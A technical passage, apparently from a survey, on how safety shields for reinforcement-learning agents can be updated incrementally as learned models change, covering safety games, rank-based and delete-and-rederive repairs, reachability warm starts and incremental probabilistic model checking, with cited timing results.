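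In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, the program typically requires less evidence to merge two situations as training goes on. Suppose driving forward has caused a crash in one corridor but never in another. While the model keeps the corridors separate, the shield permits driving forward in the second. Once the model merges them, the shield no longer permits it in either, even if the agent has not visited the second corridor since the last update.

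Splitting a state can have the same effect. Suppose two places share one state in Tappler and colleagues' model, and a certain move there has led to 90 falls in 3,000 attempts, or 3%. Later data might separate the two places, with 80 falls in 1,000 attempts at one and 10 in 2,000 at the other. The risk at the first place is then 8%. Their shield allows only actions with at least 95% of the best action's probability of staying safe, so it withdraws the move if a risk-free action is available there.

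When a shield enforces a total limit over an episode, recomputing it may remove an action even if the model has not changed. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without breaking the limit, and they show that an environment generally has many such shields. In their example with a 50% limit and two fatal actions, one saturated shield allows the first action and another allows the second. If recomputation switched from one shield to the other, it would withdraw one action and add the other.

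### Withdrawing an action that has become safer

With a relative threshold, the cut-off depends on the safest action available. If that action improves faster than the others, the cut-off can rise above their safety values, and the shield then withdraws them. A fallback rule can also lead to withdrawals when the safest action starts to meet the limit. In the table, safety means the probability of staying safe, and both actions become safer in every update.

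| Rule | Update | Safety of the action | Safety of the best action | Cut-off | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the best safety | before | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.893 | yes |
| | after | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.9215 | no |
| At most twice the lowest risk | before | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 | yes |
| | after | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 | no |
| 5% limit, with a fallback margin of 0.01 | before | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.930 | yes |
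| | after | 0.945 | 0.951 | 0.950 | no |

The changes in the first four rows can also happen in reverse. If the best action's safety drops from 0.97 to 0.94, the shield starts to permit an action whose safety has fallen from 0.91 to 0.90. So when a relative shield permits more actions, a designer cannot conclude that the environment looks safer.

In the last pair of rows, neither action meets the 5% limit before the update, so the fallback rule applies. It permits both actions because they are within 0.01 of each other. After the update, the best action meets the limit, so the fallback no longer applies. The other action is still within 0.01 of the best, but it now has to meet the limit itself, and it misses it by half a percentage point.

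If the best action's estimated safety hovers around 0.95, each recomputation can add or withdraw the second action. The change from fallback to limit is also common early in training, as in Brorholt and colleagues' experiments. Even a robust shield with nested uncertainty sets can withdraw actions in this way, because the monotonicity result applies to the safety values, not to the rule that turns them into permissions.

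### What a withdrawal does to the learner

Q-learning, the algorithm that both Brorholt and colleagues and Tappler and colleagues used, stores a value Q(s, a) for each state and action. This is an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the program moves the stored value towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action:

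Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Tappler and colleagues set the learning rate α to 0.1 and the discount factor γ to 0.9. Their agent chooses only among permitted actions, but their update rule takes the maximum over all actions, including blocked ones. After a withdrawal, the values of earlier states can therefore still depend on the value of an action that the agent is no longer allowed to take.

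Suppose the bridge is worth 10 to the robot and the road 4. At home, the robot can set out for the river, which has a stored value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, or do a local job worth 7. It chooses the river. The shield then withdraws the bridge, so the trip is now worth only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If the maximum includes blocked actions, the stored value stays at 9, because the robot can no longer cross the bridge and so never corrects the bridge's value of 10. It keeps walking to the river and taking the road when it should stay at home. If the maximum covers only permitted actions, the stored value drops below 7 after five trips, and the robot switches to the local job. In a longer task, the correction must pass back through many states, and the agent performs badly in the meantime. This could explain the temporary drop in reward that Brorholt and colleagues measured after the first update.

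Adding an action disrupts the agent less than withdrawing one. After an addition, the agent can keep following its old route and try the new action when exploration picks it. A withdrawal may force the agent off the best route it knows, and late in training it may explore too little to find another one soon. Tappler and colleagues' agents chose actions at random in 40% of their steps at the start of training and about 2% by the end of 30,000 episodes.

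## Can a safety game be solved again without starting over?

When an update adds transitions to a safety game, a program can start from the old safe region and still compute the new one exactly. When an update removes transitions, the old safe region remains valid, but a simple repair may miss states that have become safe. To find them all, the program needs some record of why each losing state was losing.

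### Solving the game once

To solve a safety game in time proportional to its size, a program must avoid re-examining the whole graph every time it removes a state. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* sets out the standard method, which works backwards from the unsafe states and uses counters. For a shield it runs as follows:

1. Give each state a counter equal to its number of actions, and put the unsafe states in a queue.
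2. Take a state from the queue and look at every transition that leads into it.
3. If the transition belongs to an action that is not yet blocked, block that action and lower the counter of the state where the agent would take it.
4. If that counter reaches zero, the state has no action left, so add it to the queue.
5. Continue until the queue is empty.

The states that never entered the queue form the safe region, and their unblocked actions are the permitted ones. The program processes each transition only once.

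On the row of three slippery tiles, every counter starts at 2. The drop blocks both actions on tile 3, and tile 3 then blocks both actions on tile 2. Tile 2 blocks only the step to the right on tile 1, so the counter there stops at 1 and the robot is still allowed to wait.

Some graphs have too many states to store a counter for each one. A circuit with 40 one-bit memory cells, for example, has about a trillion states. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2015) reports that most of the five programs entered in a 2014 contest for such problems used binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store a formula that describes a whole set of states. In each step, such a solver adds to the losing region all the states from which the environment can force a move into it. The running time depends on the size of the diagrams and the number of steps,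 so this kind of solver can also save time by starting close to the answer.

### When transitions are added

Adding transitions can only shrink the safe region, so the old region contains the new one. The program can therefore start from the old region instead of from all states and remove states as before.

The program finds the new safe region exactly. It never removes a state in that region, because every such state has an action that keeps the agent inside the region. It stops when every remaining state has an action that stays within the remaining set. The new safe region is by definition the largest set with that property, so no state outside it remains.

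If the program has kept its counters, most new transitions take almost no work to add. When the new transition leads to a safe state, or belongs to an action that is already blocked, the program just records it. Otherwise it blocks the action and any others that become unsafe as a result. Suppose the model of the three tiles contains no slip on tile 2, and the robot then slips onto tile 3 while trying to go left from tile 2. The program blocks going left on tile 2, finds that no allowed action remains there, and blocks going right on tile 1. It doesn't have to check tile 3 again.

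As long as updates only add transitions, the program blocks each action at most once and removes each state at most once. The total work for all updates is therefore proportional to the size of the final graph, about the same as solving the last game once.

The old shield and any partial result are unsafe to use until the recomputation finishes, because the set is still too large. In the example, the program removes tile 2 before it blocks the step to the right on tile 1. A robot on tile 1 that consults the shield between those two operations may still walk onto tile 2.

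### When transitions are ruled out

Ruling out transitions can only enlarge the safe region, so the old shield remains safe to use, though it may block more than it needs to. The obvious repair is to find losing states that now have an action leading only to safe states, add them to the safe region, and repeat. If it turns out that the robot cannot slip on tile 2, the repair correctly adds that tile.

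The same repair fails on a graph with just two states besides the unsafe one. Each state has a single action:

| State | Possible next states before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | s2 or the unsafe state | s2 |
| s2 | s1 | s1 |

Before the update, s1 and s2 are both losing states. After it, the agent moves back and forth between them forever without reaching the unsafe state, so both are safe. But the repair adds neither, because each state's only successor is the other, which is still listed as losing. The shield therefore continues to treat both as losing.

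In general, this repair finds the states from which the agent can guarantee reaching the old safe region. It misses any new region where the agent could stay safe forever without entering the old one, such as a patrol route that has just become safe.

The safe region is the largest set in which every state has an action that stays in the set. The empty set and {s1, s2} both meet this condition, so a computation that starts from a smaller set and adds states can stop too early. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (Firman, Maoz and Ringert, 2017) gives the general rule that a search for the largest such set can start from any set known to contain it, and a search for the smallest can start from any set known to lie inside it. After transitions have been ruled out, the old safe region is known to lie inside the new one but not to contain it, so the search for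 the new region can't start from the old one.

### Storing the distance to a violation

One cure is to store a number for each state instead of a yes or no. The rank of a losing state is the number of steps within which the environment can force a violation. Unsafe states have rank 0, and safe states have an infinite rank. For all other states:

rank(s) = 1 + max over actions, min over possible successors s′, of rank(s′)

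The agent picks the action that delays the violation longest, and the environment picks the successor that brings it soonest.

In the two-state example, s1 has rank 1 and s2 has rank 2 before the update. Afterwards, the only successor of s1 is s2, so the rank of s1 rises to 3. That is too high for a losing state in this graph, because if the environment needed three steps from one state, it would need two from another and one from a third, and only two states are not unsafe. So s1 is safe, and s2, which leads only to s1, is safe too.

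With yes-or-no labels, each state looked losing because the other did. Ranks prevent this circular reasoning because a losing state must have a higher rank than the successor that makes it losing.

Chatterjee and Henzinger (2011), in *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games*, gave the first algorithms that maintain the solution of a Büchi game while its graph changes. The algorithms extend a 1981 method for tracking distances in a graph as edges disappear. In a Büchi game, one player tries to visit certain states infinitely often. A safety game can be treated as a Büchi game in which the environment tries to visit the unsafe states and a play that reaches an unsafe state stays there. Visiting an unsafe state infinitely often is then the same as visiting it once.

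When the environment loses a transition, ranks can only rise, so the old ranks are never above the correct new ones. The program applies the rank rule wherever it no longer holds, starting at the change. Chatterjee and Henzinger prove that these corrections never raise a rank above its correct value and produce the same ranks as computing from scratch. To save work, the program also keeps a list of the successors that justify each rank. If an update removes one of several such successors, the rank doesn't change and the program stops there.

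In a graph with n nodes and m edges, each node's rank can rise at most n + 1 times, and each rise requires checking the edges into and out of that node. The total work over any sequence of deletions is therefore on the order of n × m, or about a billion steps for 10,000 nodes and 100,000 edges. If edges are deleted one at a time until most are gone, the average is about 10,000 steps per deletion, compared with about 100,000 for solving the game from scratch each time.

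This bound gives little information about how long a single update takes. Suppose s1 and s2 are part of a graph with 1,000 states, so the program can declare a state safe only when its rank passes 1,000. The two ranks then raise each other in turn, from 3 to 4 to 5 and so on, and the program takes about a thousand steps to find that a loop of two states is safe. The algorithms also handle a series of deletions or a series of insertions, but not a mix of the two. A learned model may produce both, and each insertion can undo the increases in rank that earlier deletions caused.

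### Deleting and rederiving

Database systems face a similar problem when they have to keep the results of a query up to date, and one of their solutions, known as delete and rederive, also works for shields. For every blocked action, the program remembers the transition that led it to block the action. When an update rules some of these transitions out, the program takes three steps:

1. It unblocks the actions concerned. If a losing state gets an action back in this way, the state becomes doubtful.
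2. It also unblocks every action that it had blocked because of a transition into a doubtful state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
3. It treats all doubtful states as safe for the moment and runs the ordinary backward algorithm on them, blocking the actions that can still lead to a losing state.

In the two-state example, the program had blocked the action in s1 because of the unsafe state, and the action in s2 because of s1. Ruling out the transition from s1 to the unsafe state makes both s1 and s2 doubtful. Neither can now reach a state that is still losing, so both are safe.

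This method is exact because it reduces the problem to the easy case, where the program only has to remove states. A losing state that never becomes doubtful is still losing, because the update did not affect the reasons it loses. The old safe region and the doubtful states together therefore contain the whole new safe region, and the program can remove states from that set as usual. It can include newly observed transitions in the same pass, so the method suits updates that add some transitions and rule out others.

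How much the program must recompute depends on how many states become doubtful. If half the states are losing because of one transition, ruling out that transition makes the program re-examine that whole half, even if nearly all of those states turn out to be losing for another reason too.

All of these methods require a mapping from old states to new ones. The systems that learn an automaton from experience may merge or split states in any update, and the old counters and ranks then no longer apply to those states.

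### Raising ranks as data arrive

Sağlam and colleagues used ranks in their system that learns from measurements. Given the system's bounds on the noise and on how fast outcomes change with the starting point (a Lipschitz bound), new measurements can change the game only in ways that help the controller.

Their controller must return to a goal again and again, which is a Büchi requirement. The distance to a violation isn't enough for this, because a controller that stays safe may still never reach the goal. They solve the game from the environment's side, giving each state a rank that reflects how well the environment can keep the controller from returning to the goal. New data can only weaken the environment, so these ranks can only rise. The controller wins from any state whose rank passes the maximum.

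Starting with all ranks at zero would be very slow, since the program might have to raise each rank a great many times. The researchers designed the ranks to match an ordinary fixpoint solver, so they solve the first game with that solver instead and raise ranks only afterward.

In their experiment, a simulated robot had plenty of data about one part of a floor plan and little about the rest. Data then arrived from five more rooms, one room at a time. After each room, the researchers timed both the rank update and a full solution with the fixpoint solver:

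| Room | Raising the old ranks | Solving from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7 s | 173.4 s |
| 2 | 14.9 s | 154.3 s |
| 3 | 11.7 s | 162.8 s |
| 4 | 12.8 s | 139.5 s |
| 5 | 15.2 s | 79.1 s |

The two methods found the same winning region each time, and the update was 5 to 14 times faster. The experiment suits the update because each batch of data affected only one room. If new data changed transitions all over the map, there would be less to reuse. The approach also divides the state space into a grid, which becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions.

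A shield that only has to avoid obstacles would be simpler. It could use the distance to a violation as its rank, and it would only have to track where the robot might end up. Sağlam and colleagues also have to track the cells that the robot is certain to reach if it repeats an action often enough.

### Requirements with several parts

Engineers who generate controllers from written requirements have tried similar shortcuts. They often use a format called GR(1), in which a requirement can combine safety rules with events that must keep happening, such as a lift returning to every floor as long as people keep pressing the buttons. To solve such a game, a program computes a largest set. Each step of that computation requires computing a smallest set, and each step of the smallest-set computation requires computing another largest set. A simple program restarts the inner computations from scratch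 each time they are needed.

Firman and colleagues tested a version that starts the innermost computation from earlier results. This reduces the worst-case running time from the cube of the number of states to the square. In an example with a counter that runs from 0 to 10,000, the second inner computation finishes after one step instead of 10,000.

The gains on realistic problems were much smaller. The researchers used 10 standard hardware problems and 61 sets of requirements that students had written for Lego robots. The median saving was 8% for the hardware (26% at best) and 4% for the robots (40% at best). On requirements that no controller could meet, reuse made almost no difference.

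They also reused results from one set of requirements to the next, and found the same asymmetry as with shields. When they combined several groups of requirements, they could start from the states that were winning for every group, because adding requirements can only shrink the winning region. When they dropped a safety rule, the region could grow, so they could not start the outermost computation from the old region. They could still use it to start the smallest-set computation one level further in.

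### When part of the graph is still unexplored

A program may have to solve a safety game before all the transitions are known. Some of its results are then provisional, but others are already final and don't need to be recomputed after later updates.

In *On-The-Fly Solving for Symbolic Parity Games*, Laveaux, Wesselink and Willemse (2022) worked out which conclusions are final when only part of the graph has been discovered. Their results cover parity games, a broad class that includes safety games. They mark every state that may have undiscovered successors as incomplete. A conclusion that one player wins is final if that player can win while avoiding every incomplete state where the opponent moves next. The player's own undiscovered moves can't overturn the win, since the player can ignore them. They prove that no better test is possible, because if a state fails this one, some way of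 completing the graph could overturn the conclusion.

For a shield, this means a state is permanently safe if the agent can stay safe using only actions whose outcomes are all known. For example, if the robot knows every outcome of waiting on tile 1, then tile 1 stays safe whatever the robot learns about tile 2. A losing state is permanently losing if the model already lists all the agent's actions, because outcomes added later can only help the environment.

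The test is less useful when actions have random outcomes, because an action may always have outcomes that haven't been observed yet. Unless some assumption limits the possible outcomes, data can prove that a state is losing but never that it is safe.

Laveaux and colleagues used the test to stop exploring as soon as they knew who would win from the starting state. This made solving some problems several orders of magnitude faster, and it usually added little time when the program had to explore the whole graph.

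### Warm starts for vehicles

Researchers who compute safe regions for drones and cars have studied warm starts in detail because each computation can take hours. A vehicle's states are continuous, so these researchers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which gives each state a value instead of a yes or no. The value is roughly the closest the vehicle will come to the unsafe set if it steers as well as possible and disturbances such as wind are as bad as possible. A positive value means the vehicle can stay safe. The standard computation starts with each grid point's distance to the unsafe set and revises these values until they stop changing.

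Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, started from the old values instead. They proved that the result never overstates safety, whatever the starting values, and that it is exact if no starting value is below the correct new one. The old values meet this requirement when conditions have worsened because of a larger obstacle, weaker controls or stronger wind. When conditions have improved, the old values may be too low, and the computation can settle on values below the correct ones.

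It rarely did so in their tests. It failed completely only when they started from an unrealistic function that counted every point as unsafe and sloped the wrong way everywhere. This is probably because the warm-started computation scores a path by its closest approach to the unsafe set or by the old value at its end, whichever is lower. A point that has just become safe therefore recovers its value if the vehicle can steer from there into the old safe region. A real vehicle usually can, but the loop between s1 and s2 has no path into that region.

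The table compares the running times for a simple model of a moving object and for a drone whose state has ten dimensions.

| Change | Standard start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe area grows | 6.4 s | 6.0 s |
| Unsafe area shrinks | 6.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Controls get weaker | 6.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Controls get stronger | 6.8 s | 6.1 s |
| Disturbance gets stronger | 21.4 s | 7.7 s |
| Disturbance gets weaker | 6.0 s | 11.7 s |
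| Drone gets heavier, wind stronger | 3.7 h | 2.8 h |
| Drone gets lighter, wind weaker | 0.68 h | 0.67 h |

When conditions improved, the warm start saved almost nothing for the drone. In the simple model, it was slightly faster than a fresh start when the controls became stronger, but slower in the other two cases. However, when conditions improve, every intermediate result of the warm start is already safe to use. The standard computation approaches the answer from the unsafe side, so its result cannot be trusted until it finishes.

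*Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) uses the same theory to improve an engineer's guess at a safety function. It shows that, at every stage, the safe set lies inside the one the standard computation would give for the same time horizon.

Researchers have also used the warm start in a learning loop. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) had a simulated drone measure the wind as it flew, estimated bounds on the wind from the measurements, and updated the safe region to match. A grid for all ten dimensions of the problem would have had nearly 10¹⁷ points, so they split it into two four-dimensional parts and one two-dimensional part. Even then, an update from scratch took 3.1 hours on a laptop. A warm start cut this to 22 minutes, and running it on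 a coarse grid before refining the result on a fine one cut it to 2 minutes.

Two minutes is still a long time for a drone to fly in wind stronger than its shield allows for. In the earlier system that Herbert, Choi and colleagues built on, the drone retreats during the computation to a smaller part of the old safe region, where the old assumptions about the wind still hold. They describe this retreat as overly conservative, but it gives the drone somewhere to stay until the new region is ready.

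A robot can avoid the problem if its model changes only in ways that enlarge the safe region. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) treats everything the robot's sensors have not yet covered as an obstacle. As the robot moves, the known free space grows, and so does the safe region. The robot can therefore rely on the old region while the program computes the new one, although slow updates make the safety controller interfere more often. To keep up with the sensors, the program updates the region only locally, and the result may be smaller than the true safe region.

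This guarantee holds only if obstacles don't move and sensors make no mistakes within their range. If a person walks into space the robot has recorded as free, the change is unfavourable, and the old region is no longer safe.

### The worst case

No method can make every update fast, because one transition can change the whole safe region. In a corridor of a million states where the agent can only move forward, with a room at the end where it can wait forever, every state is safe. If the agent learns that the floor of the room may collapse, every state becomes losing, and a program that lists the safe states must change a million entries. If the agent later rules out the collapse, the program must change them all back. If the model alternates between the two, the program must do this work at every update, whichever algorithm it uses.

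Reuse therefore helps most when the graph is large and each update affects a small part of it, as in the five-room experiment. For small graphs, the extra bookkeeping may not be worth the trouble. The largest environment in Brorholt and colleagues' tests had 2,000 states, and a computer can solve a safety game of that size from scratch in a fraction of a second.

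## Can safety probabilities be updated without starting over?

When new data change the probabilities in a model, a program can often reuse part of its last risk computation. If only a few states have changed, it can skip most of the model, sometimes cutting the time by a factor of 50. During learning, however, estimates shift wherever the agent has been, so most of the model changes. The program can still reuse its analysis of the graph, the list of safest actions and, with some care, the risks it computed before.

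### Computing risk in sweeps

The usual way to compute risks is value iteration. Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest probability of a violation within k steps of state s. V₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. Unsafe states stay at 1, and for every other state the program computes:

Vₖ(s) = min over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Each sweep through the states extends the horizon by one step. A shield with a 100-step horizon therefore needs 100 sweeps, and the result is exact apart from rounding.

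Suppose a robot has to wait on a narrow ledge for a lift that will take it to safety. At each step, there is a 0.05% chance that the lift arrives and a 0.05% chance that the robot falls. Otherwise, nothing happens. The robot's risk of falling is 0.05% over one step, 4.8% over 100 steps and 50% with no limit on the number of steps.

Heck and colleagues define risk without a horizon, as the probability of ever reaching a bad state. To compute it, a program repeats the sweeps, usually until no value changes by more than a small threshold in one sweep, but the values can still be far from correct at that point. With a threshold of 0.1 percentage points, the program would stop after a single sweep and put the robot's risk at 0.05% instead of 50%. Because the values start at zero and rise towards the answer, stopping early underestimates the risk.

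*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example. It uses Storm, a model checker (a program that computes such probabilities), to analyse a children's board game. With a very loose precision setting, Storm gave the players a 58% chance of winning instead of 63%.

### Choosing the worst probabilities

For a robust shield, the program must also find, in each sweep and for every action, the outcome probabilities that lie within their intervals, add up to 1 and give the highest average risk. It first gives each outcome its lower bound. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the riskiest outcome and moving to the next riskiest whenever one reaches its upper bound. For an optimistic shield, it starts with the safest outcome instead.

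| Outcome | Risk from there | Interval | Robust choice | Optimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 100% | 2% to 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Icy path | 20% | 10% to 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Dry path | 0% | 50% to 90% | 60% | 88% |
| **Risk of the action** | | | **16%** | **4%** |

With a 5% limit, the robust shield blocks this action and the optimistic one permits it. The order of the outcomes can change as the risks change, so the program has to sort them again in every sweep.

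### What a full computation costs

Pranger and colleagues measured how long Storm took to compute their traffic-light shield from scratch, and compared this with the time taken by an earlier method that treats the signal controller as an adversary and solves a game. In the table, each state is a combination of four queue lengths and two commands.

| Longest queue in the model | States, at most | MDP | Game |
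|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cars | 1,250 | 0.063 s | 1.5 s |
| 9 cars | 20,000 | 0.158 s | 632 s |
| 15 cars | 131,000 | 0.993 s | none within 900 s |
| 30 cars | 1.8 million | 15.5 s | none within 900 s |

These shields minimize an average cost, so their computation times are only a rough guide to how long safety probabilities would take to compute. In the single-crossing experiment, the cap on queue length never rose above 14 cars, and the program rebuilt the shield every 500 seconds. A fresh computation took about a second, so it fit easily between rebuilds.

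The number of states predicts running time poorly, because some models need far more sweeps than others. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu (2011), in *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, timed value iteration in PRISM, another model checker. It took 276 seconds for a protocol with 40,294 states and 3.7 seconds for a wireless network with 1.3 million. Loops that the agent rarely leaves, like the one on the ledge, are a common cause of slow convergence.

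Brorholt and colleagues describe updating the model and the shield as the most computationally intensive operations in their approach, but they give no timings. Even in their largest environment, an update with a 100-step horizon computes only about 200,000 state values, which should take a modern computer well under a second.

### Recomputing only the affected parts

Suppose a robot works in a building with three rooms connected by one-way doors. It can move freely within a room but cannot return once it goes through a door. Each room is a strongly connected component, a largest possible set of states that can all reach one another. The risk in the last room does not depend on the other two, so a program can compute it first and then work backwards. If the floor of the middle room becomes more slippery, the program has to recompute the risk in the middle and first rooms but can keep its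 results for the last.

Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu turned this into an algorithm for models whose graph stays the same while some probabilities change:

1. Mark every component that contains a changed probability.
2. Mark every component from which the agent can reach a marked one.
3. Go through the marked components from back to front and recompute their values, starting from zero.
4. Skip a marked component if its own probabilities and the values it depends on turn out not to have changed.

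The method was tested by changing the probabilities in three randomly chosen states of each model. The last two columns exclude the time spent finding the components, a step the program has to do only once.

| Model | States | Standard method | By component, from scratch | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | 2,288,771 | 1,768 s | 191 s | 24.2 s |
| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 144 s | 16.4 s | 0.9 s |
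| Consensus, 3 processes | 729,337 | 74.1 s | 10.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Consensus, 2 processes | 32,486 | 237 s | 11.1 s | 11.2 s |

In the third row, the update was about 50 times faster than a fresh computation by component, but in the last row it saved no time. The speedup depends on how much of the model can reach the changed states.

For the network-address model, working by component saved more time than reusing old results. The standard method spent 1,606 of its 1,768 seconds searching the graph for states with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, a search that Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoided. This set of states depends only on which transitions are possible, so a learner that knows the graph could do the search once and keep the result.

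The researchers also let the program skip a component when the values it depends on have changed by less than a small ε. They prove that the component's own values are then off by less than ε. This bound covers a single update, so errors could add up over a long training run. To prevent this, the program can compare the current values with those it used when it last recomputed the component, instead of those from the previous update.

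### Starting from the old values

Kwiatkowska and colleagues restart the calculation from zero within a marked component. A warm start would start from the old risks instead, but whether this works depends on the horizon.

With a fixed horizon, the old values are the wrong starting point, because running ten more sweeps from the old 100-step risks gives estimates for 110 steps. To reuse anything, the program has to store the results of every sweep, which is about 200,000 numbers for 2,000 states and a 100-step horizon. The value Vₖ(s), the risk over k steps from state s, remains correct if the agent cannot take any changed action within those k steps. If the nearest changed action is 30 steps away, the first 30 values for that state are still correct.

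Without a time horizon, the program may start from the old values, but loops can preserve errors, just as they can make a simple repair of a safety game miss newly safe states. Suppose a robot has to wait forever in a shelter that has a 1% chance of flooding at each step, so its risk of eventually being flooded is 100%. If new evidence rules out flooding, the true risk falls to zero, but the computed risk stays at 100% because each sweep sets the shelter's value to its own previous value.

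Loops can keep values too high, but values that start too low rise to the correct level. Once the sweeps have settled, the shield may therefore block too much but will not permit too much.

To remove the error, the program has to find the loops first. An end component is a set of connected states in which the agent can choose to stay forever. If it contains no unsafe state, its risk is zero. Without a horizon, the states with zero risk are exactly the safe region of the safety game, so the program can solve that game and fix those states at zero. From any other state, the agent eventually reaches either the safe region or an unsafe state, whatever it does. Value iteration then converges to the correct risks from any starting values. (Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute highest rather than lowest probabilities, so they merge each end component into a single state.)

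The program may also need to use the values before they settle. One sweep is enough to test whether it can. If no value rises, the old values are an upper bound on the risk and form a certificate like the one Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use. The values remain an upper bound after every further sweep, so the program can stop at any point. A robust shield with nested uncertainty sets passes this test if its old values passed it under the old model.

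If some values do rise, the program can use interval iteration, an algorithm by Haddad and Monmege. It computes two sets of values, one rising from 0 and one falling from 1, and the true risks always lie between them. A shield with a 5% limit can permit an action as soon as the action's upper value falls to 5%, and block it as soon as the lower value passes 5%. Here too, the program has to handle end components first, or the upper values may stop falling before they reach the true risks.

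A warm start may save less time than expected. On the ledge, each sweep removes only 0.1% of the remaining error. To get within 0.01 percentage points of the true risk, the program needs about 8,500 sweeps if it starts from zero. If it starts from an old value that is one percentage point off, which is 50 times closer, it still needs about 4,600, more than half as many.

### Reusing the old policy

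Policy iteration avoids these long runs of sweeps. The program picks a policy and solves a system of equations to get the policy's exact risk. It then changes the policy wherever another action would be safer, and repeats until it finds no improvement. On the ledge, the equation is x = 0.0005 + 0.999x, which gives 50% immediately.

*Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2012) starts this process from the best policy for the previous model. The method reuses that policy's choice in every state that appears in both models with the same options, and picks new actions only in the other states. It therefore also works when the graph changes.

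Forejt and colleagues tested the method on 13 series of models, varying one parameter within each series, such as the number of messages a device sends before it claims a network address. In the best case, the total solving time fell from 9,334 to 4,218 seconds. Three series of a consensus protocol took between 27% and 35% less time, while most of the others gained little and two became slightly slower. Building the models sped up more, becoming about 12 times faster in one case, but a learner that already knows its graph doesn't need this step.

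Policy reuse could work better for a learner than these figures suggest, because a small revision of the probabilities often doesn't change which actions are safest. In that case, the program solves the equations once, confirms that no other action is safer, and stops. *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains* (2018) points out that when the policy stays the same, some states may also keep their old values, because under that policy they cannot reach the states where probabilities changed.

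The first step already gives a usable result, because a policy's exact risk in the new model is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. If the program runs out of time, it can build a cautious shield from that bound.

### Computing only what comes next

A program can also avoid computing risks for states that the agent may never visit. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the shield while the agent acts, and only for its next decision.

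They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. A snake can turn only at crossings, so the program has time to prepare for the next crossing while the snake moves along a corridor. It builds a small model of everything that could happen from now until a fixed number of steps after that crossing, using assumed probabilities for the opponent's moves. Every transition leads forward in time, so the model has no loops, which lets the program compute all the risks in a single backward pass.

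The researchers timed 200 such computations for each horizon. Up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and the average exceeded 10 seconds close to 30 steps. For comparison, Jansen and colleagues had needed about 6 hours to compute a complete shield in advance for a similar game with a horizon of 10.

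If the opponent makes a choice while the snake is still in the corridor, some of the predicted futures become impossible. The program already computed the risks from the new situation as part of the first model, so it can look them up. Any option with zero risk stays at zero, since it was safe whatever the opponent did.

This reuse depends on the probabilities staying the same. If learning changes them, the stored risks are out of date. This does little harm, because the program stores only the risks for the near future and uses the new probabilities for the next decision anyway. Könighofer and colleagues suggest the method for changing environments, but their experiments used a model of the opponent that was given in advance.

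Online shielding has no guaranteed maximum computation time, so it suits only agents that can wait for a late answer. If the agent has to decide at every step, there is almost no time to compute between decisions, and the models become much larger. The computation also has to continue after training. When the researchers removed the shield from trained deep-learning agents, most of those trained with it collided more often than those trained without it.

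### When every probability changes a little

Component-wise reuse works well when three states in a million change, but a learner changes many more. In Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft environment, the 1,000 episodes between updates produce up to 20,000 observations in a model with 1,665 states. Even one observation of an action in a state shifts every estimate for that state and action, all 162 of them in Pranger and colleagues' example.

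The shape of the environment can make this worse. In a grid where the agent can walk back and forth between any two cells, all the cells belong to the same component, so a single new observation marks the whole grid for recomputation. The method helps more in environments where the agent cannot turn back, but even there, the agent collects data along the routes it uses, so new data changes many components at once.

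The program cannot ignore small revisions either, because their effects build up over many steps. Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die in their board game with an interval from 5/36 to 7/36, a change of less than 3 percentage points either way. The players' best chance of winning was 63% with the exact probabilities, but with the intervals it ranged from 43% in the worst case to 80% in the best. The ε rule does not help here because it applies only to components whose own probabilities have stayed the same.

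Learning can also prevent a step that reduces the work of a full computation. Storm can merge states that behave identically, which removed 95% of the roughly 22,500 states in the board game. In a learned model, two states that are actually identical usually have slightly different estimates because the agent has collected different data in each, so Storm cannot merge them exactly unless it pools their data.

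If the graph is known, the safe region and the order of the components stay valid through all these revisions. Even when the program has to recompute every component, the order lets it finish each one before starting on those that depend on it. The program can also compute independent components in parallel. For the network-address model, Kwiatkowska and colleagues cut a full computation from 191 to 78 seconds by using four processor cores.

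## Can a shield computed in advance for many models replace recomputation?

Parametric model checking solves the model once with symbols in place of the unknown numbers, so each update only requires putting new estimates into a formula. It works well for a handful of unknowns on a fixed graph, but becomes impractical when every transition probability is unknown, as is usual when an agent learns its model from scratch.

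### Turning the risk into a formula

Suppose the robot needs several steps to cross the bridge. In each step it falls with probability p, gets across with probability q, and otherwise stays on the bridge. Let x be the probability that it eventually falls. The robot either falls in the current step or stays and faces the same risk again:

x = p + (1 − p − q) · x

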